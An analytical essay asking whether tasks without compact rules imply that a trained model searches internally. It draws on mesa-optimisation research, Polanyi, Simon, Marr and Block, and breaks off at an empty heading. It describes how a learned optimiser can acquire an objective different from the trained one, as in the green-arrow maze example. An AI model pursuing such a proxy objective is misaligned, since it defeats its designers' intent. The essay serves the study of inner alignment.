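# Tasks that are hard to specify and tasks that require search: whether one implies the other

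## The inference from "no compact rules" to "internal search"

Learned optimisation would occur if a machine learning system, trained to do some task, ended up running an optimisation process of its own. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, want to know which tasks make this likely. A lack of compact rules for a task directly shows only that the task is hard to describe. It doesn't directly show that doing the task takes internal search, a form of optimisation in which a system generates several candidate answers, evaluates them and gives the best. Search can seem the natural conclusion because no lawyer can write down compact rules for deciding disputes well, and no novelist can do so for writing good novels, so a system that does either well would seem to need some other method.

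### Base optimisers and mesa-optimisers

A conventional programmer works out a procedure and writes it as code, whereas a machine learning programmer writes a measure of success and leaves a training algorithm, usually gradient descent, to find the procedure. The algorithm trains a model, in most cases a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. Gradient descent repeatedly measures how well the model is doing and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that improves the score. The final parameters, which no person chose, encode the procedure.

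Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked when such a procedure would itself be an optimiser. They defined an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans, strategies or the like for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent meets this definition because it searches through possible parameter settings. A route planner that compares routes by length also meets it. If gradient descent produces a model that meets the definition too, the training process is called the base optimiser and the trained model is called the mesa-optimiser (*mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*, one level below instead of one above). The mesa-optimiser is the network itself, running a particular kind of algorithm, and not a smaller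 agent inside it.

People worry about this because training, not the programmers, produces a mesa-optimiser's objective, which could differ from the one the programmers trained it on. A model trained on mazes where a green arrow always marks the exit might learn to search for green arrows, and it would still search for them competently in a maze where the arrow is somewhere else.

The word "internally" matters because, as Hubinger and colleagues write, "whether a system is an optimizer is a property of its internal structure", not of its input-output behaviour. In their example, a designer searched through possible shapes for a bottle cap that would keep water in the bottle, but the cap itself does not search. They say the same of image classifiers, which are optimised for low error during training but do not, in general, optimise anything when they run.

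Two tic-tac-toe programs illustrate the point more clearly than a bottle cap can. One follows a short list of rules (complete a line if possible, otherwise block the opponent's line, and so on). The other contains only the legal moves and the winning condition. On each turn it plays out every way the game could continue, which from an empty board means at most 9! = 362,880 orders of filling the squares, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. If both programs play perfectly and break ties between equally good moves in the same way, they will make the same move in every position, and no opponent could tell them apart, even though only the second is an optimiser.

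Evan Hubinger defended the definition on these grounds in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. He said that nobody can tell from a model's behaviour in training whether it has an internal objective or a bundle of heuristics that gives the same results, and the two may behave very differently once circumstances change. He also had a practical reason. Training favours some internal structures over others, such as simple ones, and nobody can ask whether it favours optimisers without first saying what an optimiser looks like on the inside. He gave the example of OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level. It plainly behaves as if it is trying to win, but Hubinger guessed that it consisted mostly of heuristics, with little search and no very coherent objective represented anywhere. When the host asked how often trained networks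 are mesa-optimisers, he said he had no idea, though he suspected that most systems of the time were not.

So a claim that some task produces mesa-optimisers is a claim about how the trained model works internally. Good performance on the task does not establish it, even if the performance looks purposeful. Anyone who argues for it from the nature of the task has to explain why only internal search could produce that performance.

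### The inference in steps

The following version of the argument from missing rules is a reconstruction. Several writers come close to it, but none of those discussed below states it in full.

1. Nobody can write compact rules for giving legal rulings or for writing novels. *(A claim about the designer's description.)*
2. So no simple rule-following algorithm gives good rulings or writes good novels. *(A claim about the solver's algorithm.)*
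3. So a model that does either of these things well must search internally.

At the word "so", step 2 moves from a claim about what people manage to write down to a claim about algorithms, including ones that nobody has written or could write. The first claim is at best weak evidence for the second, as machine learning shows. A trained network's parameters are a complete and exact procedure for the task, even though the people who trained it could not write that procedure themselves.

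The lack of compact rules is a reason to train a model. The draft textbook chapter *Inner Alignment* introduces machine learning as what developers turn to when a solution is too hard to code by hand. But it adds that developers have minimal control over the type of algorithm they get, and that training could return any class of algorithm that scores well. The need for training therefore leaves open whether the resulting procedure compares candidates.

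The phrase "rule-following" creates a second problem for step 2, because in one sense every program follows rules, including one that searches. Breadth-first search, which explores all paths through a maze in parallel until one reaches the exit, takes perhaps a dozen lines of code. If step 2 denied that *any* simple algorithm could do the task, it would also rule out simple search algorithms, which would undermine step 3. The argument needs "rules" to mean only those that lead from the case to the answer without weighing candidates against each other.

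That narrower notion is easier to illustrate than to define. Harth's explainer *Inner alignment explain like I'm 12 edition* (2020) contrasts a cat classifier, which applies rules to an image, with a maze solver, which runs a search. A reader asked what the conceptual difference was, since one could probably redescribe the classifier's steps as a search over some space and the maze solver's as the rule "return the shortest path". Harth replied that he didn't know, and suggested as a stopgap that the dangerous systems are those with a very large set of possible outputs, some of them harmful. That may be a fair test for danger, but it does not distinguish search from applying rules, because a system could produce any of those outputs with or without comparing alternatives.

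The forum post *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* gives a more usable definition, in which search means evaluating a number of candidates before returning the best one. The more candidates a process considers, the more search-like it is. Gradient descent and A\* (a standard route-finding algorithm) are central examples, and a thermostat is clearly not one. This makes search a matter of degree, which is probably right for neural networks. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* attributes more search to current models than most posts do, but still predicts that it will take the form of "a messy stack of heuristics combined with search-like abilities" rather than a separate search module. If search is a matter of degree, "must search internally" is vague until someone says how much search, and the absence of written rules doesn't determine the amount.

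### What the tic-tac-toe remark does and does not license

Even if one grants step 2 in the narrow sense, step 3 does not follow. In the paper that introduced the mesa-optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues note that simple rules solve tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a base optimiser has no need to produce a mesa-optimiser for it. They add that human survival on the savanna did seem to benefit from one. A reader who sees these examples together may infer that any task without simple rules requires search, but the examples do not establish this.

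The remark supports only this conditional:

- If simple rules suffice for a task, the task does not need search.

The inference requires a different one:

- If simple rules do not suffice for a task, the task needs search.

Inferring from the tic-tac-toe conditional that a task needs search whenever simple rules do not suffice is the fallacy of denying the antecedent. Nobody needs a car to reach a shop next door, but it does not follow that everyone needs a car to reach a shop farther away, because some of those shops are a ten-minute walk away. The conditional does imply its contrapositive, that simple rules do not suffice for a task that needs search. This applies to tasks already known to need search, but does not help identify them.

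(The true conditional is also weaker than it may look. "No need" does not mean "no search". The tic-tac-toe program that plays out every continuation is searching on a task that does not call for it, and a training process could in principle produce such a thing.)

A network might handle a task that has no compact rules by mapping each case directly to an answer, through learned associations too numerous and tangled for anyone to write down. Such a mapping is a direct policy, and it involves no comparison of candidates when the network runs. Hubinger and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. They observe that, for many models of their day, developers used vastly more computation to train a model than to run it. Under those conditions, it seemed generally favourable for the base optimiser to do most of the optimisation work in advance, which leaves a learned algorithm that is "simply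 a network of highly-tuned heuristics".

The inference needs another premise, that no algorithm without search, however long and messy, could do the task within the model's limits on size and running time. That may be true for some tasks, but it is a strong claim about computation. It would need support from facts about the task's structure, which a lawyer's inability to say what makes a good ruling does not provide.

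It would be unfair to attribute the reconstructed inference to the 2019 paper, which gives other grounds for expecting mesa-optimisers, chiefly the diversity of situations a model must handle, the pressure of training towards compressed policies, and the need to model human beings. None of these starts from what a designer can write down. In a forum discussion of the paper, one participant did suggest criminal judgments and fiction as tasks where imitating human output might require something like human reasoning inside the model. But the participant chose these examples because they involve modelling humans, and called the argument speculative.

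### Arguments from sheer difficulty

Contributors to online alignment forums have argued something closer to the inference, but from the difficulty of a task rather than its lack of compact rules. One contributor described the simplest form of a view on which natural language is so hard to handle without agent-like processing that, if some future GPT model (OpenAI's line of language models) can handle it, we should assume that agent-like processing is going on inside. The contributor said it was unclear how much weight this view deserved, and described the argument as fully general, applying wherever a relatively weak learning algorithm meets a relatively hard task and hardly depending on which task it is. That generality is awkward because the argument rests entirely on the premise that the task is too hard to do any other way, and offers no independent support for that premise.

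A longer version holds that mesa-optimisation is the natural answer to any "sufficiently difficult" training objective. In a complicated environment, using high-level descriptions saves memory and computation, as when predicting the Earth's orbit by treating the Earth as a single point instead of tracking its atoms. Hard domains such as mathematics contain many such levels, each with its own rules, and there is no way to tell in advance how many a system will meet. Past some point, one general ability to pick up new rules and perform well under them takes less memory and computation than separate heuristics for every level. That ability includes a notion of a goal, so the system is an optimiser.

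The author presents this argument as speculative, and the meaning of "optimiser" changes along the way. The author defines an optimiser as a very advanced learning algorithm that can master virtually any environment. A reader objected that such a system need not choose its actions by ranking plans against a metric, and the author replied that a system cannot improve without some measure of how it is doing. That may be true, but the base optimiser already has such a measure during training, and the question was whether the model itself contains one and searches with it. The argument also depends on how many different rule sets a system must handle, not on whether a designer could write out the heuristics it uses. The author accepts that an agent trained on one video game with fixed rules can get by on heuristics specific to that game.

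The clearest case of moving from a claim about the designer to a claim about the solver is in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, a 2019 post by Hubinger that is separate from the paper. Hubinger suggests that the simplest program that solves a sufficiently complex task is likely to be an optimiser, but warns in a footnote that this does not carry over straightforwardly to actual machine learning systems. The post is mainly about the *fastest* program, modelled as the smallest circuit that solves the task. Suppose the task is to classify an image according to a set of labelled examples supplied with it. Hubinger proposes that the fastest way to handle all tasks of that form is quite plausibly to run some kind of machine learning on the examples, because "that's what we do".

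A commenter pointed out that we train image classifiers because we cannot write a program that recognises images directly. Such a program would be faster if we could find it, and a speed requirement would replace the search with its result. On this view, we use learning when we do not know enough to write good heuristics directly, and the best algorithm need not share that limitation. Hubinger replied that some sets of tasks are too large for ready-made answers. For finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex function (a bowl-shaped one, with no false bottoms), it is hard to see what would beat following the slope downhill, and a table of stored solutions would grow with every function added. The commenter conceded the point about tables but still expected a combination of very good heuristics to win for any reasonably structured set of inputs. By then the two were arguing about how many different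 instances a solver must handle and how much structure they share, and no longer about whether anyone could write the rules.

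## What it means for a task to be hard to specify

When people say that nobody can write down the rules for a task, they may mean any of four things:

- People can do the task but cannot say how they do it.
- Nobody can state a test that separates good answers from bad ones.
- The task has no short description, so there is nothing compact to write down.
- People disagree about what a good answer is, or have never settled it.

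A judge and a novelist could both complain that their work has no rules and mean different items on this list. A complaint about a specification, which states what counts as doing a task correctly, also differs from a complaint about a method, which is a way of doing the task. For example, most people cannot explain how they pick out a friend in a crowd, but they know exactly what would count as success.

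### Methods that people cannot state

Michael Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, used the word "tacit" for knowledge that people have but cannot tell. A cyclist can ride well with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how they keep their balance. Similarly, people can tell a friend from strangers at a glance, even though any description of the friend's face would also fit many strangers. Polanyi noted that the British police used a file of 550 facial characteristics, such as sets of eyes, lips and chins, to help witnesses assemble a suspect's likeness, and even the finished composite served only as one clue among others.

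Some experiments he cited suggest how to detect tacit knowledge. Psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon anticipated the shock when they saw those syllables, but misidentified them when asked which they were. One can make the same comparison between doing and telling for a whole task by having a skilled person write instructions and someone without the skill follow them to the letter. If the second person does much worse, the instructions leave out something the first person knows.

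This test measures only what people can currently say. Polanyi accepted that motion studies, which break a skill into muscular movements, can uncover parts of a method that skilled people could not describe. He thought such studies are always incomplete, because a learner must still discover the knack of coordinating the movements. But he allowed that someone might find out how cyclists balance, since his point was that cyclists can balance without knowing how they do it.

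The economist David Autor applied the idea to automation in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). To write a conventional program, a programmer must first understand every step of the task. Computers therefore took over tasks with exhaustive rules, such as multiplication and payroll, but made much less progress on tasks that people understand only tacitly, such as developing a hypothesis or organising a closet. Autor named this obstacle "Polanyi's paradox". It concerns what programmers knew, and does not establish what kind of program would have done these tasks.

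### Answers that nobody can test

John McCarthy (1956), in *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, called a problem well-defined if there is a test for proposed solutions that confirms any correct one in a finite number of steps. Formally, a well-defined problem consists of a machine *m* and a target *r*, and a solution is any number *n* for which *f<sub>m</sub>(n) = r*, where *f<sub>m</sub>* is the function that the *m*-th Turing machine (an idealised computer) computes. For example, suppose that *n* encodes two whole numbers greater than 1, that the machine multiplies them, and that the target is 91. Anyone who can multiply can check that 7 and 13 solve the problem, even if they don't know how to factorise a number.

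Given such a test, a machine can find a solution, if one exists, by trying every candidate in order. McCarthy compared this to looking for a proof by checking all possible English essays. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, the 1955 document that gave the field its name, contains the same definition and also describes the method as inefficient. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Marvin Minsky called all well-defined problems trivial in one sense, because blind search would eventually solve them, but noted that such a search in chess would involve about 10<sup>120</sup> move choices. McCarthy wrote in *Commentary on "The inversion ..."* (1982) that working backwards from the test, with no other knowledge of the subject, had not seemed promising even at the time.

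This early work connects search with problems that have a test for success, since trial and error requires some way to recognise it. But the tasks in the argument from missing rules may well have no such test.

McCarthy added that some worthwhile problems are not well-defined. People may have more or less satisfactory answers to them but no way to decide, in a reasonable time, whether they could improve on those answers. The psychologist Walter Reitman called such problems ill-defined and gave the example of composing a fugue. Herbert Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, quoted Reitman's observation that a composer starts with one main constraint, that the result be a fugue, and generates the others while composing. Simon's own example was an architect, who begins with a budget and some idea of the client's needs but no definite criterion for a finished house.

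A problem can be "ill structured" in Simon's sense even if there is a definite test for its solutions. He listed six characteristics of a well structured problem, the first of which is a definite criterion for testing solutions and a mechanical way to apply it. Others are that the solver can represent every state of the problem and accurately predict the effects of actions. The last is that all this takes a practicable amount of computation. Chess fails this last condition because, although a best move exists in principle, a program usually cannot compute it and has to maximise a rough estimate instead.

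Simon denied that ill structured problems need a new kind of solver. He imagined an architect working on one small, well structured problem at a time while recalling new requirements from memory. Thinking about the heating system, for example, reminds the architect of the indoor temperature it must maintain and the coldest weather to expect. Simon based this account partly on an existing search program, the General Problem Solver, so the architect does search for solutions to the small problems. But Simon argued that known methods could be enough for such tasks, which doesn't show that the tasks require search.

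A task has a test if some procedure, fixed before anyone sees the answers, can sort acceptable answers from unacceptable ones with a practicable amount of work. Grammatical speech has such a test even though its method is tacit. Native speakers cannot state most of the grammar they follow, but they immediately agree that "the cat sat on the mat" is an English sentence and "cat the on sat mat the" is not. McCarthy wanted a test that a machine could carry out. A panel of native speakers is a weaker kind of test, since they can apply it reliably but cannot write it down. A task can also have an explicit method and no test, as when a committee follows a published procedure for choosing a city's slogan but has no test of whether the slogan is any good.

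### Tasks with no short description

A task may also be hard to specify because no compact rules for it exist. The usual measure is description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, the number of bits in the shortest program that produces the behaviour.

If a task is to answer yes or no to every string of 20 bits, a table of the answers takes 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, bits, one for each string. If a coin toss decides each answer, the table almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. In general, for inputs of *n* bits there are 2<sup>2<sup>*n*</sup></sup> possible tables, but fewer than 2<sup>2<sup>*n*</sup>−*k*</sup> programs shorter than 2<sup>*n*</sup> − *k* bits. Each program produces at most one table, so fewer than one table in 2<sup>*k*</sup> has a program that short. For the 20-bit task, fewer than one table in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten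 bits out of the million.

Such a table is hard to specify only in this sense. Anyone who has the table can easily check an answer by looking up the row. They can state this method just as easily, and there is nothing to dispute.

Minsky cited Claude Shannon's related result that an electrical switching circuit needs about 2<sup>*n*</sup> contacts to compute the average function of *n* on-off inputs. He called this a disaster, but said it does not usually strike when people build interesting machines, presumably because they combine functions they have already found useful. So although nearly all possible tasks have no short description, this is weak evidence about the tasks people care about, which are far from a random sample.

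A short program for a task shows that the task is easy to specify in this sense, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the task is hard to specify, because no general procedure can calculate the length of the shortest program. For example, the digits of π look random, and someone who tried to compress them without knowing where they came from would probably give up, yet a short program can print as many of them as anyone wants. Similarly, novelists have not found compact rules for good novels, but this is weak evidence that there are none.

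### Criteria that people dispute or leave open

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated what he called the "open texture" of legal rules with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The ban plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle or a toy car. Hart thought that general words always leave some unclear cases, because lawmakers cannot foresee every situation and have not decided what they would want in each. A court that rules on the bicycle therefore has to use discretion, and its decision partly makes the rule.

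Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, held that even hard cases usually have a right answer, which a judge finds by working out the best justification of the law as a whole. If he was right, the criterion for the bicycle case already exists, and the case is hard because judges cannot easily state or test that criterion. So philosophers disagree about the sense in which rulings are hard to specify, as well as about particular rulings.

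People can contest a ruling even when everyone involved can explain their method. One judge might count anything on wheels that carries a person as a vehicle, and ban the bicycle. Another might ask what the rule is for, conclude that it is meant to keep motor traffic away from pedestrians, and allow the bicycle. Each judge can state a short test and check a ruling against it, but they have no criterion in common.

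*Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) argues that social policy problems are "wicked" partly because a pluralistic society has no indisputable public good and no objective definition of equity. A planner could know exactly how a new road would affect every household and still have no agreed way to decide whether the result was fair.

One can test for a dispute of this kind by giving competent judges the same answer and all the relevant facts. If they still disagree about whether the answer is right, they are using different criteria. If they agree but cannot explain why, as with grammar, the task is hard to specify because their knowledge is tacit. If the criterion has not been settled, the judges may have no firm verdict until someone settles it.

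### Marr's Type 2 theories

The vision researcher David Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, drew a distinction that is easy to confuse with all of these. Some problems have what he called a Type 1 theory, which states cleanly what the system computes and why, independently of the algorithm. One example is the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into frequencies. The same theory covers a serial computer program and an arrangement of lenses, though they carry out the transform in very different ways. Marr later expanded this idea into three levels of analysis.

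Other problems may have only a Type 2 theory. In these, many processes act at once and their "interaction is its own simplest description". Marr thought predicting how a protein folds was a promising candidate. Many forces act on the chain of amino acids as it moves, but only a few matter at any moment, and those few are decisive. A simplified theory has to leave some forces out, so it will fail if most of them are crucial at some stage. Neural networks have since learned to predict the folded shapes of many proteins well without first being given a simple theory of folding. Marr also suggested that English syntax might have no Type 1 theory, and that its rules might instead resemble built-in conventions for turning thoughts into a sequence of words.

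Marr's example from vision shows how someone might give up a Type 1 theory. Béla Julesz had proposed that people can tell two textures apart only if certain simple statistics of their light and dark points differ. But Julesz himself found pairs of textures that differed in those statistics and still looked the same. Marr replaced this theory with a collection of processes that group marks in the image, with messy details and seemingly arbitrary preferences for vertical or horizontal arrangements. He expected such untidiness, since evolution would have added new visual abilities one at a time.

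A system has a Type 2 theory when no account of it is simpler than a description of its interacting parts. This definition doesn't specify what the parts do. Marr's visual processes group marks, and the protein researchers he described ran detailed simulations until the molecule settled into a stable shape. Neither description includes a step that compares several finished answers and returns the best. Another system's parts could include such a step, but one would have to examine them to find out.

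Marr also cautioned that failing to find a Type 1 theory does not show that there is none, and that a simple theory may underlie a large, clumsy program without its programmers noticing. He added that the two types are ends of a spectrum.

In the LessWrong post *David Marr on two types of information-processing problems*, nhamann applied the distinction to AI alignment and guessed that "Friendliness", roughly the property of an AI that reliably acts in humanity's interests, is a Type 2 problem. If so, designers should not expect to find a tidy theory of Friendliness, but they could not infer from this whether a Friendly system searches.

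### Examples and ratings in place of a specification

Machine learning lets developers train a system on a task that they cannot specify in writing, because they can show it what they want instead. In the simplest case, they collect inputs *x<sub>1</sub>*, ..., *x<sub>N</sub>* and have people supply the right answer *y<sub>i</sub>* for each. Training then adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the average error:

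L(θ) = (1/*N*) Σ ℓ(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x<sub>i</sub>*), *y<sub>i</sub>*)

Here *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is the model's answer and ℓ is a penalty for differing from the human answer. The formula is compact, but it contains nothing about faces, tumours or whatever else the model is learning to recognise. That information comes from the labels. People who recognise faces tacitly can label photographs without explaining how they do it.

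Labels are less useful where a task has no single right answer, as with a summary or a poem. Developers can then show people two of the model's outputs, ask which is better, and train the model to produce more outputs like the preferred one, often using a second model trained to predict people's choices. Minsky had already pointed out that a device that picks the better of two attempts cannot make a problem well-defined by itself, because it never identifies an attempt as good enough. But if its choices are transitive (whenever it picks A over B and B over C, it also picks A over C), they at least define progress, and a machine can do the best it can in the time available.

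Ratings from several people with different criteria may not meet even that condition. Suppose three readers rank three poems from best to worst. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so they don't define progress. Developers can avoid the cycle by using a single rater or by averaging scores, but then their choice of rater or averaging method determines which poem counts as better in training, even though the readers still disagree.

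Examples cannot help a model predict new cases if the task has no pattern. A model that has seen half of a random yes-or-no table will get about half of the remaining answers right, however large it is, because the rows it has seen contain no information about the others. So when a trained model does well on photographs of people it has never seen, this is evidence that the task has some pattern that could shorten its description, though the full description might still be very long.

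Even when a task is regular, examples never fully specify it. Polanyi argued that a teacher who defines a word by pointing at instances leaves a gap that the learner has to bridge, and that a learner who succeeds has discovered something the teacher could not tell them. A model faces a similar gap, since many functions fit the same examples. In the mazes where a green arrow always marks the exit, every training example is consistent both with heading for exits and with heading for green arrows.

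Autor described machines that learn from human examples as inferring the rules that people tacitly apply. That may sometimes happen, but training only rewards matching people's answers, and a model can do that in a different way. So training a model on examples instead of giving it written rules is not evidence that it uses either a direct policy or internal search.

### Five tasks compared

The answers in the table depend on how one describes each task. "Chess" could mean winning a game or finding the best move in one position, and "a poem" could mean any sonnet or a good one. The column on short descriptions has the most unknowns, because a trained model gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest description. A face-recognition network with 100 million parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 200 megabytes. Those 200 megabytes, plus a short program to run the network, fully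 describe a way to recognise faces as well as the network does, but nobody knows how much shorter the shortest such description is.

| Task | Do people lack a statable method? | Is there no usable test for success? | Is there no short description? | Do people dispute the criterion or leave it open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting numbers | No. Programmers know many methods. | No. Check that the numbers are in order and that none is missing or added. | No. A few lines of code are enough. | No. |
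| Chess | Largely yes, for strong human players. | No for a finished game. In practice, yes for many single moves. | No. The rules plus exhaustive search make a short program, though it is far too slow to run. | No. |
| Face recognition | Yes. | No. Compare the answer with the person's known identity. | Unknown. | No. |
| Legal ruling | Partly. Judges give reasons, which may not be the whole of how they decided. | Yes in hard cases, mostly no in routine ones. | Unknown. | Yes in hard cases, mostly no in routine ones. |
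| Poem | Yes. | No for form, such as a sonnet's 14 lines. Yes for quality. | Unknown for good poems. | Yes for quality. |

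## What it means for a task to require search

All four ways of being hard to specify concern what people can say about a task, whereas a claim that the task requires search concerns every system that could do it, including systems nobody has built. The meaning of this claim depends on how much time and memory the systems may use and on what counts as search, which writers on mesa-optimisers dispute.

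### Comparing candidates

Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* uses "search" in the narrow sense of comparing candidates and returning the best. The route-finding algorithm A\* does this with a list of partial routes. It scores each one by adding the distance covered so far to an estimate of the distance left, such as the straight-line distance to the destination, and then extends the one with the lowest total. If one partial route has covered 4 km with 5 km left in a straight line, and another 3 km with 8 km left, A\* extends the first, because 9 km is less than 11 km. It stops when the route with the lowest total has reached the destination. No road is shorter than a straight line, so none of the unfinished routes could turn out to be shorter.

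Gauss-Jordan elimination, a standard method for solving linear equations, calculates the solution without evaluating any other possibility, so Vendrov thought it would be strange to call it a search algorithm. Given x + y = 10 and x − y = 4, it subtracts the first equation from the second, which leaves −2y = −6, so y = 3 and x = 7. A search program might instead try pairs of numbers until one satisfied both equations.

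Using a lookup table isn't search in the narrow sense either. A program may have to scan the table for the row that matches the question, but it doesn't check possible answers against the question.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control* (2019), argued that people use the word "optimiser" for two different kinds of process. A selection process can try any of its options and learn how good each one is, and only its final choice matters. This is roughly search in the narrow sense. A control process gets only one path through the world, where every action counts and can change which options remain.

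A thermostat is a controller. It measures the temperature and turns on the heating if the room is too cold, without comparing the effects of other actions. Demski's main example of a controller was a heat-seeking missile, which may even contain a simple model of where its target is. He thought missiles probably steer by explicit formulae, but said he wasn't sure about real ones. Many real missiles do use such a formula, proportional navigation, which makes the missile turn faster when the direction to its target changes faster. Such a missile can follow a target that is trying to escape without comparing possible courses.

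Some systems combine search with control. Every move in a game of chess counts, so playing chess is a control problem, but a conventional chess program chooses each move by examining many possible continuations. Demski called this a common pattern, because putting search inside a controller is the best way people know to build very powerful ones. This does not rule out a powerful controller that contains no search. Demski also warned that he had no formal definition of either cluster and was still somewhat confused about the distinction.

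### General problem-solving

A search can proceed in steps that each rule out many plans without considering any of them individually. John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, complained that many people instead picture all search as thinking up complete plans and discarding the bad ones. For example, someone planning a trip to the supermarket may notice that there are shops everywhere but that their time is limited, so they look for a gap in their calendar before choosing a shop. Then they remember that frozen food has to go straight home, so they look for a gap near the end of the day.

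Even A\* gets from Los Angeles to Seattle by finding routes to places in between, such as Sacramento and Portland, rather than by generating complete routes and comparing them. Wentworth also explained a general method for producing the estimates that guide A\*, which is to ignore some of the problem's constraints. If one ignores the walls of a maze, the shortest path to the exit is a straight line, and its length suggests which direction to try first in the real maze. The same method can be used in many other kinds of problem, as the shopper does by thinking only about time.

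Wentworth therefore defined general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal, from a fairly broad range, and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. Comparing candidates is only one way to do this. The most important property is that the process is retargetable. A\*, for example, will find a route to a new destination if someone supplies one.

Several readers thought this was too broad. One said it seemed to include lookup tables and every other way of solving problems, and Wentworth replied that it excludes methods specific to a small number of problems. Vendrov said it would include Gauss-Jordan elimination. Oliver Sourbut raised a similar case, inverting a matrix to find the line that best fits some data. He would reserve "search" for algorithms that weigh proposals. On his account, the weighing happens when someone recognises the type of problem,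 recalls matrix inversion and judges that it will work. Someone with good enough judgement might consider only one proposal, which makes this a borderline case for the narrow sense.

| System | Does it compare candidates? (narrow sense, or selection) | Does it steer something as events unfold? (control) | Does it solve a broad range of problems? (Wentworth's sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A\* | Yes. It compares partial routes. | Not by itself. | Yes. It accepts any start and destination on any map. |
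| Thermostat | No. | Yes. | No. It only regulates temperature. |
| Guided missile | No, if it steers by formula. | Yes. | No. It only pursues targets. |
| Gauss-Jordan elimination | No. | No. | Disputed. It handles all systems of linear equations, but nothing else. |
| Lookup table | No. | It can, if its rows match sensor readings to actions. | Not in practice. A table that did would be too large to build. |

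### Which sense the argument about mesa-optimisers needs

Vendrov and Wentworth disagreed partly about what "search" means. Vendrov said that A\* and gradient descent typically evaluate millions of candidates on realistic problems, whereas a person might evaluate a few dozen and otherwise rely on abstractions and analogies. He concluded that human problem-solving is not very search-like. Wentworth agreed that people work mostly with abstractions and analogies, but regarded this as a more advanced way of searching. To avoid confusion, Vendrov adopted Demski's word "selection" for what he meant by "search".

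But Wentworth also had a substantive disagreement: he maintained that the argument for expecting mesa-optimisers needs the broad sense. According to that argument, a program that works out what to do in each situation can be much shorter than a list of what to do in every situation, so training that favours short programs would favour it. Wentworth seems right that this argument does not depend on comparing candidates, because a short program that calculated each answer directly, as elimination does, would save just as much space.

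However, this weakens the argument as support for internal search in the narrow sense, because the argument gives a reason to expect general methods, and only some general methods compare candidates. Wentworth's definition also concerns a process's inputs and outputs, while Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimiser by its internal structure. An impossibly large lookup table could return a good plan for every problem in a broad range, but it would not be an optimiser under their definition.

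After reading Wentworth's post, Vendrov accepted that general ways of producing estimates, such as ignoring constraints, were a strong reason to expect trained models to contain something like A\*. He still rejected the argument from short programs because he doubted that gradient descent favours them.

Demski's later post *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* places strategies on a scale instead of drawing a line. The scale starts with brute-force search, followed by search guided by estimates, and then methods such as binary search, which use a problem's structure but still go through possibilities. Next come methods such as calculus, which find solutions directly, then decision trees, and finally lookup tables. Demski included them all, arguing that a system that effectively pursues the wrong objective is equally worrying wherever it falls on the scale. Richard Ngo had pointed out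 that such a broad category covers any highly competent policy.

Demski's proposal may be sensible for someone worried about what a system will do. But it would make the inference from missing rules to search trivial, because "this task requires search" would then mean little more than "this task requires competence". The inference is interesting only if "search" has its narrow sense, in which a model compares candidates.

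### What a large enough table could do

A task requires search if every system that does it searches. A single system that does the task without searching would show that the task doesn't require search. If a task's inputs have a maximum length, the number of possible inputs is finite, so a system could look up a right answer to each one in a table.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used this idea to argue that intelligence depends on how a system processes information and not only on its behaviour. Suppose people had written down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. A machine could then talk to someone for an hour by repeatedly finding a conversation that begins with the exchange so far and giving its next line. Its replies would be as sensible as a human's, but Block denied that it would be intelligent, because it would only be looking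 things up. Whether a system searches also depends on how it processes information. A table with a good move for every chess position would play chess well without looking ahead, even though chess is the standard example of a task for a search program.

The computer scientist Hector Levesque objected to arguments of this kind in *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009). His main target was John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese gives fluent Chinese replies by following a book. Levesque replaced it with a simpler room, where a person who cannot add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return the sum of each. The room contains Book A, which has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person turns to the chapter given by the first number, then to the section given by the second, and so on until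 they reach an entry that contains the sum.

Although the whole list of numbers fits easily on one page, Book A needs (10<sup>10</sup>)<sup>20</sup> = 10<sup>200</sup> entries. Levesque put the number of atoms in the universe at about 10<sup>100</sup>, so every atom would have to store 10<sup>100</sup> entries. With the more usual estimate of about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, each would have to store 10<sup>120</sup>. A partial table of 10<sup>20</sup> entries, which Levesque considered about the limit of what anyone could build, would have a 1 in 10<sup>180</sup> chance of covering a random list.

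Block's table shows that no such task requires search if memory is unlimited, but we can infer little from this about systems that could exist. It is more useful to say that a task requires search *within certain limits*, meaning that any system must compare candidates to do the task accurately enough on inputs of a given length, within a given amount of memory and time.

Levesque's alternative to Book A, called Book B, is the size of a pamphlet. It contains a table of the 100 sums of two single digits, plus instructions for using it to add a column of digits, write down the last digit of the result and carry the rest to the next column. Levesque argued that someone who memorised Book B would really be adding. But they would not be searching, because they would never consider a wrong sum and reject it. Showing that a task requires search therefore means ruling out every compact procedure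 that calculates the answer directly, as well as showing that a table would be too large.

### Counting questions

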